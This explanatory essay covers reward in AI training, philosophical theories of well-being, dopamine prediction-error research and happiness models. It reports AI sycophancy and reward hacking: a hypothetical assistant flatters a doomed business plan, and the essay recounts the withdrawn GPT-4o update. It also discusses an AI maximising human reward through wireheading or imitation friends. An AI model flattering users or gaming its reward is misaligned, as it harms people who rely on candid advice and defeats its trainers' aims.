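# Reward signals in AI training and human well-being

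## Reward in machine learning and satisfaction in human life

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a person or program gives the result a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. AI companies use this method in the later stages of building language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The reward there usually comes within seconds or minutes, in a form such as a rating, a choice between two answers, or a passed test. Much of what people want from advice takes longer to show, and they may not know for months whether they are glad they took it.

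A person who plans to leave a salaried job and open a shop for restored furniture might show the business plan to an AI assistant. The plan is weak because it has no estimate of how many people nearby buy such furniture, and the rent alone would use up the person's savings within half a year. The assistant calls the idea exciting, praises the shop's name and suggests ways to publicise the opening. The person rates the reply highly. Six months later the shop has closed, the savings are gone, and the person regrets the venture and wishes the assistant had asked about customers.

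A user can rate a response highly and later regret it, and be sincere both times. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that when users ask a language model about relationships, hard decisions or long-term goals, what they want to hear often differs from what serves them best. They point out that a caring mentor does not tell a protégé that every idea is good.

### Reward, return and horizon

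A system's policy is the rule that maps its situation to an action. For a language model, the situation is the conversation so far, the action can be a whole reply, and the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible reply. Training adjusts the model to increase the average reward of its replies.

Where actions have lasting effects, rewards arrive in a sequence, and the quantity to maximise is their sum, the return. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, defines the return from step t onwards as

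Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. The return can also be written as Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁, the current reward plus the discounted return from the next step on. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and Murphy calls such a system myopic. If γ is a little below 1, distant rewards keep some weight, and the sum stays finite even over an endless sequence of bounded rewards. One can also read γ as assuming that the interaction has a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step, so a γ of 0.99 corresponds to an average lifetime of about 100 steps.

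In the furniture shop example, the same events in the person's life can give a positive or a negative return, depending on the discount factor γ. Suppose each step is a day, the good rating counts as +1 today, and the regret counts as −5 after 180 days. With γ at 0.99, the regret's weight shrinks to 0.99¹⁸⁰, or about 0.16. The regret then takes 0.82 off the return, which remains positive at 0.18. With γ at 0.999, the weight is about 0.84 and the return falls to −3.2.

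The sum can also leave out a late consequence entirely. The horizon is the period over which consequences count toward the reward, and in the training of chat assistants it commonly ends with the reply or the conversation. Anderson and colleagues observe that platforms rarely find out whether a conversation later helped with the problem that prompted it. If nobody asks the shopkeeper after six months, the −5 is never recorded, and the encouraging reply goes unpenalized even with a γ of exactly 1.

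The value function gives the expected return from a given situation under a given policy. *Reinforcement learning*, Haas's guide for philosophers of mind, explains the difference between value and reward with a cup of coffee. Drinking the coffee is rewarding, and grinding the beans has a high expected value because it leads to the drinking, even though it isn't rewarding itself. Similarly, an awkward question about customer numbers might be valuable despite being unwelcome when asked, but only if it leads to some later reward.

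### Where a language model's reward comes from

Developers combine several sources of reward. The best known is human comparison, which is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and that model's score serves as the reward. Paid workers still make such choices. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 lists preference selection among the tasks of its crowd workers.

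Users supply ratings too. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to the model GPT‑4o that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as a reward signal. The shopkeeper's rating would be one such signal among many, since OpenAI also considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its written rules for its models. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour.

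In mathematics and programming, a program can check the work without anyone's opinion, by comparing the answer with a known solution or running the code against tests. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), reward models built on preferences apply broadly but can be opaque, while automatic checks are reliable but require outcomes that a program can check. For example, no program can check on the day of the conversation whether the furniture shop will survive.

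AI judges make it possible to reward answers to such open-ended questions. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) describes how the reward is usually calculated. Each question has a rubric, which lists criteria with positive or negative weights. A judge model marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of all the positive weights. Suppose a rubric for the business plan gives 5 points for noticing the missing estimate of demand, 3 for suggesting a cheap trial and 2 for courtesy, and takes off 4 for groundless praise. The encouraging reply is courteous but full of groundless praise, so it earns (2 − 4)/10, or −0.2. A courteous reply that notices the missing estimate, suggests a cheap trial and avoids groundless praise earns 1.

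A rubric can thus favour candour without a six-month wait, provided that its writer already knows which features of a reply lead to good results. The judge can also misapply it. Plesner and colleagues trained small Qwen3 models under a range of judges, then had three stronger models grade the outcome. A judge that agreed more closely with these graders did not reliably train a better model. On a set of medical questions, for example, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.37 after training under GPT oss 20B and 0.46 under Grok 4.20, although GPT oss 20B had agreed more closely with the graders. A very weak judge left the smallest model well below its untrained score. The result is encouraging for anyone who has to pay for judges, but it has less bearing on benefit, because AI graders assigned the final scores by reading the answers and the study did not follow up any patients.

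### Accounts of well-being

Whether the assistant's reply was good for the shopkeeper is a question about well-being, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains as how well a person's life is going for that person. Philosophers usually follow Derek Parfit's 1984 division of theories of well-being into three kinds, based on pleasure, the fulfilment of desires, or lists of objective goods. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a broader classification, and social scientists often work with a fourth idea, satisfaction with one's life.

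Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the classic source, measured both by their intensity and duration. On this account, the pleasure of the encouraging reply was a real benefit, as were the excited weeks of fitting out the shop, but the worry over rent and the months of regret count against them. The rating reflected something that matters to well-being but covered only a few minutes of the person's experience.

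Desire theorists judge well-being by whether people get what they want. The simplest version counts current desires, so the shopkeeper, who wanted to open a shop and did, is better off. However, desires conflict and change. One could add up their fulfilment over a whole life, but Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure and produces a strong desire for itself every morning. With a free and endless supply, an addict would fulfil thousands of desires, yet few people would see any reason to start. Some theorists therefore give priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, and others to the desires a person would have with full information. An informed shopkeeper would probably have wanted a market trial before giving notice. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a desire theory has to count actual desires, so giving people what they would want only if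 they knew more does not yet benefit them. The candid reply does benefit the shopkeeper if it serves a wish the shopkeeper already has, such as keeping the savings.

Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good for people whether or not people enjoy or want them. Knowledge and friendship are often on the list, and some theorists add autonomy, which means living by one's own informed choices. The encouraging reply left the shopkeeper with a false belief about the plan. On this view, that would be a loss even if the shop had prospered by luck. The shopkeeper may also have gained skill and self-knowledge from six months of running a business, and these would be good for the shopkeeper despite any regret about those months. Critics call such lists elitist. One response is a hybrid theory, in which the listed goods benefit people only if they also enjoy or want them.

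On a life-satisfaction view, a person's life goes well to the extent that they judge it favourably as a whole. The philosopher L. W. Sumner defended a theory based on this idea in 1996. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* treats it as a form of desire theory about one's whole life rather than a separate theory. In the furniture shop example, a person may bitterly regret the venture but remain content with life overall, in which case the bad advice did little harm by this measure.

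### Momentary and reflective satisfaction

The shopkeeper's high rating expressed momentary satisfaction, which is how pleased a person is during an experience or just after it. The regret shows a lack of reflective satisfaction, which is the considered approval a person later gives to a choice, a period of life or a whole life, knowing the relevant facts.

In *Living, and thinking about it*, the psychologists Kahneman and Riis similarly distinguish experienced well-being (a person's feelings from moment to moment) from evaluated well-being (the person's overall judgement of the same period). The two usually agree, but they can differ. Kahneman and Riis describe a music lover who listens with delight to a long symphony until a scratch near the end of the disc makes a shocking noise. The noise ruins only the memory, because half an hour of pleasure has already taken place, although people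 say that such an ending ruined the experience. Kahneman had earlier regarded evaluations only as flawed indicators of experienced happiness. He gives up that view in the chapter because people base decisions on their evaluations and care about the story of their lives. In a study of holidays by Wirtz and colleagues, the enjoyment people recalled predicted whether they wanted to repeat the trip, but the enjoyment they had reported at the time did not.

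Reflective satisfaction requires knowing the relevant facts as well as evaluating the outcome later. A shopkeeper who blames a rainy spring, and never learns that the street had too few customers, lacks those facts. Even with the facts, a considered judgement is evidence of well-being, not well-being itself. It is good evidence because the person has lived through the consequences and can weigh them against personal priorities that no outsider knows as well. But memory can distort the judgement, as with the symphony, and so can luck. If the plan had been sound and a flood had closed the shop, the person might have regretted the venture just as much, even though the flood would not have made the advice any worse.

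The standard by which people judge their lives can also change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) describes a cancer patient who is more satisfied with life after the diagnosis than before, having come to prize gratitude and fortitude, but who still believes that life was better before. Neither judgement is mistaken. The same entry notes that satisfied people may have set a low bar. On most of the accounts above, a person can sincerely approve of a life that is going badly. Only life-satisfaction theorists come close to equating approval with well-being, and even for them the approval must be of a whole life, not of a single purchase, conversation or shop.

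### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A trainer who wants an assistant to benefit people, and who rewards high ratings, is using a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the actual goal. Proxies are unavoidable and often work well. OpenAI notes, for example, that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Problems begin when training optimises for the proxy. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

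Suppose that a reply's rating depends partly on how much it helps and partly on how much it flatters. While all replies flatter about equally, differences in rating reflect differences in help, so the rating is a fair guide to helpfulness. Training then favours whatever raises the rating. If flattery is easier to produce than insight into the furniture trade, flattery will increase, and ratings will rise while helpfulness stays the same or declines. The past agreement between ratings and helpfulness gives little protection, because it held among the old model's replies, which all flattered about equally.

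Reward hacking is the plainest form of this result. A system earns a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing system that is rewarded for contact with the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. The system need not intend to cheat. In language models, a familiar form is sycophancy, which is pleasing but unwarranted agreement or praise, like the assistant's praise for the business plan. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT‑4o within days because the model had become markedly sycophantic. The company believed that a new reward signal based on user feedback had probably contributed by weakening the main reward, which had held sycophancy in check. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had attributed the error to too much focus on short-term feedback.

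### Three relations between reward and satisfaction

Discussions of reward and satisfaction easily confuse three relations that need separate evidence. One is that reward can serve as a model of human motivation. Neuroscientists use the mathematics of reinforcement learning to explain how people and other animals learn, and the shopkeeper's excitement might have a place in such a model. The fit is imperfect because, as Haas stresses, a researcher designs a machine's reward, whereas no outside party scores each thing an animal does.

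Human satisfaction can also be the source of an AI system's reward, as when a shopkeeper gives an answer a thumbs-up and that rating is used in training. This can happen even if human motivation does not work by reward and the system does not share the pleasure behind the rating.

Training on the thumbs-up makes similar replies more likely. We can't infer from the source of the reward whether the system comes to value approval, the shopkeeper's good, or nothing in any real sense of "value". It could learn bad habits from a reward based on wise human judgement, or happen to learn good ones from a crude reward.

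The furniture shop case therefore raises two questions. The first is whether a reward, which is a number assigned to an action, can represent reflective satisfaction, which is a judgement that may come months later and cover a whole period of someone's life. The second is what a system learns to pursue when the reward it is trained on is only a proxy for that judgement.

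## Learning signals, pleasure and mood in the brain

Reinforcement learning got its name and first ideas from experiments in which animals received food within seconds of acting. Despite this origin, the method can take account of distant outcomes, such as a shopkeeper's regret six months after a conversation.

*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces the ideas behind prediction errors to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who studied how cats solve puzzles by trial and error. His law of effect holds that animals repeat actions with pleasant outcomes and drop actions with unpleasant ones. Early researchers also assumed that animals connect any two events that happen close together. In the late 1960s, Leon Kamin showed that closeness is not enough for learning. A rat that already expects food after a light learns nothing about a sound later added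 to the light, because the food is no longer a surprise. In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this finding into an equation in which the less an animal expects an outcome, the more it learns from it. Their model treated each trial as a single event and ignored the passage of time within it. In the 1980s, the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto removed that limit with the temporal-difference rule.

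### The temporal-difference rule

A return includes rewards that have not arrived yet, so a learner cannot check its prediction of the return straight away. The temporal-difference rule checks the prediction against the learner's own prediction one step later. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, write the prediction error as

δₜ = rₜ + γV(t + 1) − V(t)

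Here V(t) is the return that the learner expects at step t, rₜ is the reward it receives and γ is the discount factor. The error is therefore what the learner received, plus what it now expects, minus what it expected before. In the simplest version of the rule, the learner then corrects its old estimate by a fraction of the error:

new V(t) = old V(t) + αδₜ

The fraction α is the learning rate.

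Suppose a rat hears a sound and then finds a piece of cheese worth 1. The learning rate is 0.5, γ is 1, and nothing follows the cheese. The sound starts with a value of 0, so the cheese produces an error of 1, and the sound's value rises to 0.5. On the second trial the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the value rises to 0.75. On the third trial the error is 0.25. The reward is the same each time, but the rat learns less from it. If the cheese fails to appear once the sound's value has reached 1, the error is −1 and the value drops.

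Now let a light come on before the sound.

| Trial | Error when the sound follows the light | Value of the light afterwards | Error when the cheese follows the sound | Value of the sound afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.69 | 0.125 | 0.94 |

The light gains no value on the first trial, because the sound predicts nothing yet. From the second trial on, the light gains value from the sound alone. With more trials, its value approaches 1, or 0.9 if γ is 0.9. In a longer chain of cues, value spreads back towards the start in the same way over repeated trials.

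This is how the rule deals with the credit assignment problem. Schultz and colleagues give the example of a rat that takes a wrong turn in a maze and reaches a dead end many steps later. Once the squares near the dead end have low values, the squares before them lose value too, and eventually so does the wrong turn. Programs that learned by this rule have played backgammon at master level, even though a player wins or loses only at the end of the game.

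The rule is therefore short-sighted only if γ is low or the rewards stop before the consequences arrive. If someone entered the shopkeeper's regret as a negative reward after six months, the same rule could in principle carry it back to the original reply.

Such a late entry creates practical difficulties. The rule needs repeated experience to carry a value back over many steps, and six months of running a shop contain many events. The rule also assumes that the learner's description of the current situation contains everything needed to predict what comes next. If that description leaves out the original advice, the rule can't carry the value back to it.

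### Dopamine and prediction error

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that certain neurons in the midbrain release into areas involved in movement, motivation and choice. Schultz and colleagues bring together recordings from single dopamine neurons in alert monkeys. In one task, a monkey received a drop of juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, the burst followed the light instead, and the juice produced no response. When the juice failed to arrive, the neurons' firing fell below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due, more than a second after the light.

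The temporal-difference error follows the same pattern. In a simulation by Schultz and colleagues, the first cue came at step 10 and the reward at step 60, and over repeated trials the error moved from the reward to the cue. Later work supports the idea that the signal covers more than the next reward. According to *Updating dopamine reward signals* (2013), in a task with several steps, dopamine neurons reflected the difference between the sum of several future rewards and the monkey's prediction of that sum. The task was short, however, and Schultz and colleagues did not know how far into the future such predictions could reach.

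Recordings show only that the two signals resemble each other. Dudhabhate and Costa also describe an experiment in which Steinberg and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons in rats with light. The stimulation made the rats learn about a cue that, as in Kamin's experiment, they would otherwise have ignored. This suggests that the dopamine signal can drive learning.

The temporal-difference theory does not explain everything dopamine does. Only 55 to 80 per cent of the neurons in the original recordings responded as described. Dopamine also rises gradually as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, and it responds when one reward replaces another of equal value. Some of these findings need only adjustments to the theory, but Dudhabhate and Costa consider others harder to reconcile with it, especially evidence that dopamine supports learning without any reward. They expect researchers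 to either improve the theory considerably or abandon it.

### Liking and wanting

A signal can change behaviour without being pleasurable. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge separates "liking", the pleasure taken in a reward, from "wanting", the motivation to pursue it that the reward or its cues trigger. The two usually occur together, so to tell them apart, an experiment needs a measure of pleasure that doesn't rely on how hard an animal works for something. Berridge used facial reactions. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter.

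Berridge, Terry Robinson and colleagues used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still licked their lips as normal rats do when sugar water was put into their mouths. In a later study, mice with a mutation that kept their dopamine unusually high went more directly to a sweet reward than ordinary mice, but showed no stronger signs of enjoying it. Berridge's group could increase the signs of enjoyment by other means, such as injecting opioid drugs into a small part of the nucleus accumbens, a structure deep in the forebrain.

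Rats can't report pleasure, so their facial reactions are only an indirect measure of it. But the results make it hard to treat dopamine as the brain's pleasure signal. They also help explain addiction, in which craving can grow while enjoyment fades. A trial has found a similar gap between craving and enjoyment in people who use AI systems.

Wanting also depends on more than past rewards. The essay *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* discusses an experiment by Berridge and colleagues with animals that had learned to avoid very salty water. When the experimenters deprived them of salt for the first time in their lives, the animals went after it at once. Under the temporal-difference rule given above, the water's value could not have risen until the animals tasted it again in their new state. The essay concludes that even simple learning systems in the brain can change their goals without relearning.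 A reader replied that the animals may instead have imagined how the salt would taste. Either way, the reward value of an outcome changes with the body's needs, whereas a trainer usually fixes an AI system's reward in advance.

Dopamine is involved in movement, working memory and learning without reward. Popular writing often calls it the chemical of craving, and serotonin the chemical of contentment. Berridge's work gives some support to this description of dopamine, but it is too narrow. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014) note in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* that raising dopamine does not by itself change people's overall mood. It may still change how they react to events. In a study of 30 people, Rutledge (2016) found that L-DOPA, a drug the body turns into dopamine, increased happiness after small rewards.

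The second half of the contrast, which links serotonin to contentment, is weaker. Common antidepressants raise serotonin within hours but take weeks to improve mood, and some people who take them feel emotionally flat rather than content. Serotonin also helps regulate sleep, appetite and digestion. The contrast therefore does not provide a biological basis for the difference between momentary and reflective satisfaction.

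### Happiness as prediction error

If reward corresponds to pleasure, happiness might correspond to another quantity in reinforcement learning. In *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Daswani and Leike (2015) propose that this quantity is the temporal-difference error. They look for a definition that matches common intuitions and data from people, and leave open whether any artificial system feels anything.

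Daswani and Leike's argument against defining happiness as reward is partly mathematical. Adding 100 to every reward would not change which choices are best, but it would greatly increase happiness defined this way. A prediction error compares rewards with expectations, so the addition makes no difference to it once expectations have adjusted. Daswani and Leike divide the error into the surprise in the present reward and the change in what the agent expects later. In their example, Mary gets a free drink on a plane just before an announcement that the engines have failed. The drink is a pleasant surprise, but her outlook worsens so much that she is unhappy overall.

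Under this definition, Daswani and Leike prove that an agent with full knowledge of its world has an expected happiness of zero. Good and bad luck can still surprise the agent, but they cancel out on average. In a world without chance, its happiness is zero at every step, whether it gets a feast every day or a beating every day. Cheese brings no happiness to a rat that has fully learned what the sound means. If the sound comes at random times, hearing it makes the rat happy, but each silent moment is slightly disappointing.

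Pessimism has the opposite effect. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9, and an agent always expects a return of −10. A reward of r then gives an error of r + 0.9 × (−10) + 10, or r + 1, so the agent is always happy. But its estimates never change, so they cannot guide its choices, and Daswani and Leike agree that it would not act sensibly.

Daswani and Leike could reply that the agent with the daily feast still has pleasure, since they identify pleasure with reward. Their "happiness" is then closer to pleasant surprise than to well-being in any sense that philosophers discuss. People enjoy a morning coffee they fully expected. Surprise is also not always welcome. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* (2022) contrasts gambling tasks, where happiness rises with positive prediction errors, with studies of perception, which link positive feelings to successful prediction.

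### Happiness during a game

Rutledge and colleagues measured how happiness changes from moment to moment. In their first experiment, 26 people lay in a brain scanner and made 150 choices between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. If they chose the gamble, they saw the result six seconds later. After every two or three choices, they answered the question "How happy are you at this moment?" by moving a cursor along a line.

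The researchers explained the answers with this equation:

Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ φᵗ⁻ʲCRⱼ + w₂ Σ φᵗ⁻ʲEVⱼ + w₃ Σ φᵗ⁻ʲRPEⱼ

Each sum runs over all trials j up to the current trial t. CR is the certain reward if the person chose it, EV is the gamble's average value if they chose the gamble, and RPE is the prediction error when the gamble paid out. The constant w₀ is the person's baseline mood, and the other weights measure how strongly each kind of event affects happiness. The forgetting factor φ (written γ in the original) lies between 0 and 1. It reduces the influence of past events, unlike a discount factor, which reduces the influence of future ones.

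From the laboratory data, Daswani and Leike give weights of 0.52 for guaranteed rewards, 0.35 for expected values and 0.8 for prediction errors. Suppose someone takes a gamble with equal chances of paying £2 or nothing. The expected value is £1, so winning nothing gives an error of −1 and changes happiness by 0.35 − 0.8 = −0.45. If the gamble had been between nothing and a loss of £2, with the same odds, getting nothing would have raised happiness by 0.45.

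On average, the equation explained 47 per cent of the variation in each person's ratings. The average forgetting factor was 0.61, so a pound won five trials earlier had only 8 per cent of the effect of a pound just won. People earned £28.51 on average but were no happier at the end than at the beginning. Rutledge and colleagues concluded that momentary happiness reflects whether things are going better than expected, rather than how well they are going.

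They found the same pattern in a phone game with 18,420 unpaid players. FORRT's *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, an entry in a replication atlas, also lists a preregistered repeat by Vanhasbroeck and colleagues (2021) that mostly confirmed the results.

Even so, the phone data do not show that expectations matter more than rewards. When Daswani and Leike reanalysed them, the equation explained a median of 47 per cent of the variation, while their own definition explained 41 per cent and a simple running total of recent rewards explained 46 per cent. They call the comparison inconclusive because the expected reward in the game was close to zero, so prediction errors were almost the same as rewards.

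Other experiments separate the two better. Rutledge and colleagues hid the outcomes of half the gambles from 21 people, who were happier after choosing a gamble with a positive expected value even if they never saw the result. When people did see the outcome, a higher reward raised happiness and a higher expectation lowered it. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020) used a task in which the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability. Happiness followed errors about the probability, which people needed to learn, but not the part of the surprise that taught them nothing useful.

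The brain scans give weaker evidence. Activity in the ventral striatum, which receives much of the midbrain's dopamine, varied with the same quantities as happiness did and predicted later happiness ratings. But a statistical test did not show that events affected happiness through this activity.

Besides money, doing a task well can also please people. In *A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward*, Chew, Blain and colleagues (2021) had 33 people choose between two boxes of points and then steer a cursor past four barriers. Only the points affected their pay. On a scale from 0 to 100, average happiness was 63.5 after a clean run and 60.0 after a collision. This gap was only slightly smaller than the one between the better box (63.8) and the worse box (59.5). When the researchers added a term for steering well, their equation explained 26 per cent of the variation in happiness, up from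 19 per cent.

*Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* (2026) extends the equation to decisions that affect another person and finds that a version with terms for responsibility fits best. Happiness during a task seems to depend on several kinds of event, so money alone would predict it poorly.

### Habituation and comparison

Habituation is the fading of a response as its trigger becomes familiar. Psychologists use the term "hedonic treadmill" for people's tendency to return to their usual level of happiness after good or bad events. Daswani and Leike explain this tendency by learning, since happiness returns to zero as expectations catch up. They admit that their explanation does not account for why people have different baselines. The return to baseline is also often incomplete, for example after the onset of a serious disability.

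Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, ask why evolution might have produced creatures that adapt to good fortune and compare what they have with something better. They simulated simple learners that searched a grid for food, and gave them an internal reward of

f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Here r is the reward from the task itself, Q is what the learner expects from its action, and ρ is its aspiration level. The second term represents habituation and the third comparison. The researchers searched for the weights and aspiration levels that led to the most food, and treated f as the learner's momentary happiness.

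In a small grid with food in a fixed place, learners that used only the task's reward collected an average of 1,322 units over 2,500 steps, while learners that used only the comparison between that reward and an aspiration level collected 2,097. With an aspiration level of 0.9, every empty square gives a reward of −0.9, so the learner soon prefers squares it has not tried. Learners without an aspiration level valued all empty squares equally and moved at random until they reached the food.

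Habituation helped when the food moved. In a simpler example, a learner that receives 1 at every step, with γ at 0.99, learns to value the food's location at 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. After the food is gone, it keeps returning for a long time while this estimate falls. A learner with an aspiration level of 0.95 receives only 0.05 per step and values the location at 5, so it leaves much sooner. In the full grid, with food that moved every 1,250 steps, learners collected 840 units using only the task's reward, 2,669 using comparison, and 2,846 using both comparison and habituation.

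The most successful learners were often dissatisfied. In a task where ten options constantly changed in value, the best strategy was to raise the aspiration level at every step. Learners that did this earned 34,609 units, compared with 32,220 for learners that used only the task's reward, but their internal reward kept falling as their earnings grew. An aspiration level that was too low made the learner content to stay on empty squares, so it would probably never find the food.

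Dissatisfaction did not always increase earnings. When ten options had nearly equal value, comparison made the learner less happy by this measure without changing its earnings. In a stable task with clearer differences, a standard method that tries uncertain options first earned 4,876 units, while the best comparing learner earned 4,796. Comparing learners did better than that method when the options suddenly swapped places, and those with a rising aspiration level did better when values changed constantly. So dissatisfaction can make a simple learner explore, but other methods can too.

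The simulations show that habituation and comparison could have been useful, but not that they evolved for this reason. Dubey and colleagues acknowledge that they do not clearly distinguish liking from wanting. A low f drives their learners onwards, but its resemblance to an unpleasant feeling is an assumption of the model.

### From mood to judgements about a life

All these models of happiness deal with short periods. With a forgetting factor of 0.61, an event ten trials ago keeps less than 1 per cent of its original effect. That may describe mood during a game well, but people judge a marriage or a career over a much longer period.

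*Between Pleasure and Contentment* (2016) points out that researchers use a separate question to measure happiness with life in general. Rutledge and colleagues asked their participants such a question before each experiment. While participants considered their momentary happiness, activity in the brain's right anterior insula rose with the rating they gave, but the strength of this link was unrelated to how happy they were with their lives. Rutledge and colleagues say that life satisfaction might reflect the sum of momentary happiness over a longer time, but their experiments did not test this.

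Another proposal, from *An Adaptive Motivation Approach to Understanding the ‘How’ and ‘Why’ of Wellbeing* (2022), connects the two through memory. It holds that people remember situations that produced large prediction errors, and that these memories form the basis of their later reflections on their lives. The closing of the furniture shop would then weigh heavily because it came as a shock. But the shopkeeper would still have to decide how much the lost savings matter compared with the skills gained, and the size of the shock does not determine the answer.

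## Would a life high in reward be a good life?

The models of mood cover a few minutes of a game. A person's reward function, the rule that determines which events reward the person and by how much, could in principle be used to score a whole life. If an AI system learned this rule for one person and arranged that person's life to maximize reward, it is not obvious that the person would be better off.

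In *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), the philosopher Patrick Butlin starts from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that AI systems should learn what individual people value and take their objectives from it. But people value things in several ways. They choose some things over others, they have desires and beliefs about what is good, and their brains attach values to actions without their noticing. They also have a reward function, meaning dispositions to enjoy certain things or find them rewarding. These ways of valuing can conflict. For example, a smoker may buy cigarettes every day but want to stop. Butlin asks whether the reward function would be a good thing for an AI to learn.

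### What the AI's target has to achieve

Butlin's test is that a life scoring highly by the chosen values must be good for the person who holds them. As a rough check, Butlin uses an objective list of goods: friendship, knowledge, pleasure, happiness, virtue, achievement and the development of one's abilities. A high-scoring life that lacked one of these would be a warning sign, even for someone who rejects the list as a theory of well-being.

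The other check is a thought experiment. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagines a machine that stimulates the brain to produce any experience a person wants. The customer floats in a tank with electrodes attached, believing that they are writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thinks we would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do things, not just feel as if we are doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has spent years in a tank is neither brave nor kind. Finally, the machine would limit us to a reality that people have made.

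A hedonist can reply that the refusal shows what people want rather than what is good for them. In a later version of the argument, from 1989, Nozick denies that it rests on desire. He holds that contact with reality matters whether or not we want it, and that we want it because it matters. He also asks what we would wish for our children. Few parents would choose a very satisfying life for a child if the satisfaction depended on friends who only pretended to admire the child's work and a partner who was secretly unfaithful.

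Wireheading goes further than the experience machine because a wirehead triggers the reward signal directly, without even a simulated friend or novel. The name recalls experiments such as one in 1954, when James Olds and Peter Milner let rats stimulate their own brains by pressing a lever. Butlin advises caution about any target that would give high scores to a life of simulated experience or direct brain stimulation.

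### The case for optimism

Butlin notes that the reward function has two roles in reinforcement learning. It defines the best behaviour as whatever brings the most reward, and it describes the feedback from which the agent learns. Butlin bases the human version on the feedback role, defining a person's reward function as an innate disposition to treat certain stimuli as valuable for the purpose of learning what else to value. The word "innate" excludes learned values, which can also give value to other things, as the sound did to the rat's light.

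On this reading, food, sex and some kinds of social contact are rewards, and injury and illness are negative rewards. Ice cream, books and particular friends are not rewards, because people have to learn to value them. An AI that maximised this function would therefore have no direct reason to keep a person's old friends in their life, and would do so only if new friends would bring less social reward.

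Butlin still sees reasons for optimism. If high social reward requires real friendships and family ties, a high-reward life would contain them, along with plenty of food and little physical suffering. It would presumably also be happy. Knowledge and achievement are the goods most likely to be missing, but psychologists argue that people learn, explore and play for the sake of the activities themselves. Some computer scientists explain this by treating progress in learning as a reward in itself.

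Animal experiments give this idea some support. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, describes a 1957 study of rats in a figure-eight runway. Horizontal stripes on the walls of one loop looked nearly constant to a moving rat, while vertical stripes on the other gave a changing pattern. Rats that first preferred the horizontal stripes later spent most of their time with the vertical ones, while rats that first preferred the vertical stripes rarely switched. The experimenters concluded that animals prefer stimuli a little more complex than those they are used to. Barto counts curiosity among the primary rewards because it does not depend on an earlier link with food or another biological need. Singh, Lewis and colleagues add an evolutionary reason in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. In their computer experiments, the reward signals that best served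 evolutionary success could also motivate agents to do things for their own sake.

An AI that maximised rewards for progress would keep setting the person slightly harder problems. That could be an excellent education, but a well-designed video game does the same and might bring just as much reward. The argument about friendship has a similar gap, because Butlin assumes that only real relationships bring high social reward, but a convincing imitation of a friend might bring it too.

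### Three grounds for pessimism

Butlin's first reason for pessimism, which concerns the boundary between an agent and its environment, widens the gap. In the usual diagram of reinforcement learning, the environment sends the agent a reward, but nothing outside an animal sends it numbers. Barto therefore concludes that the agent in the diagram is the part of the animal that learns from reward, rather than the whole animal. The "environment" then includes the rest of the animal's brain, where all reward signals arise. An electrode in the right place is another way for this environment to deliver a high reward, so brain stimulation could produce a high-reward life.

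One can avoid this result by drawing the boundary around the whole person and using "reward" for outside events, such as a meal or a visit from a friend. Barto similarly distinguishes rewards, which are objects or events, from reward signals in the brain. The equations work with either boundary, so the choice needs some other justification.

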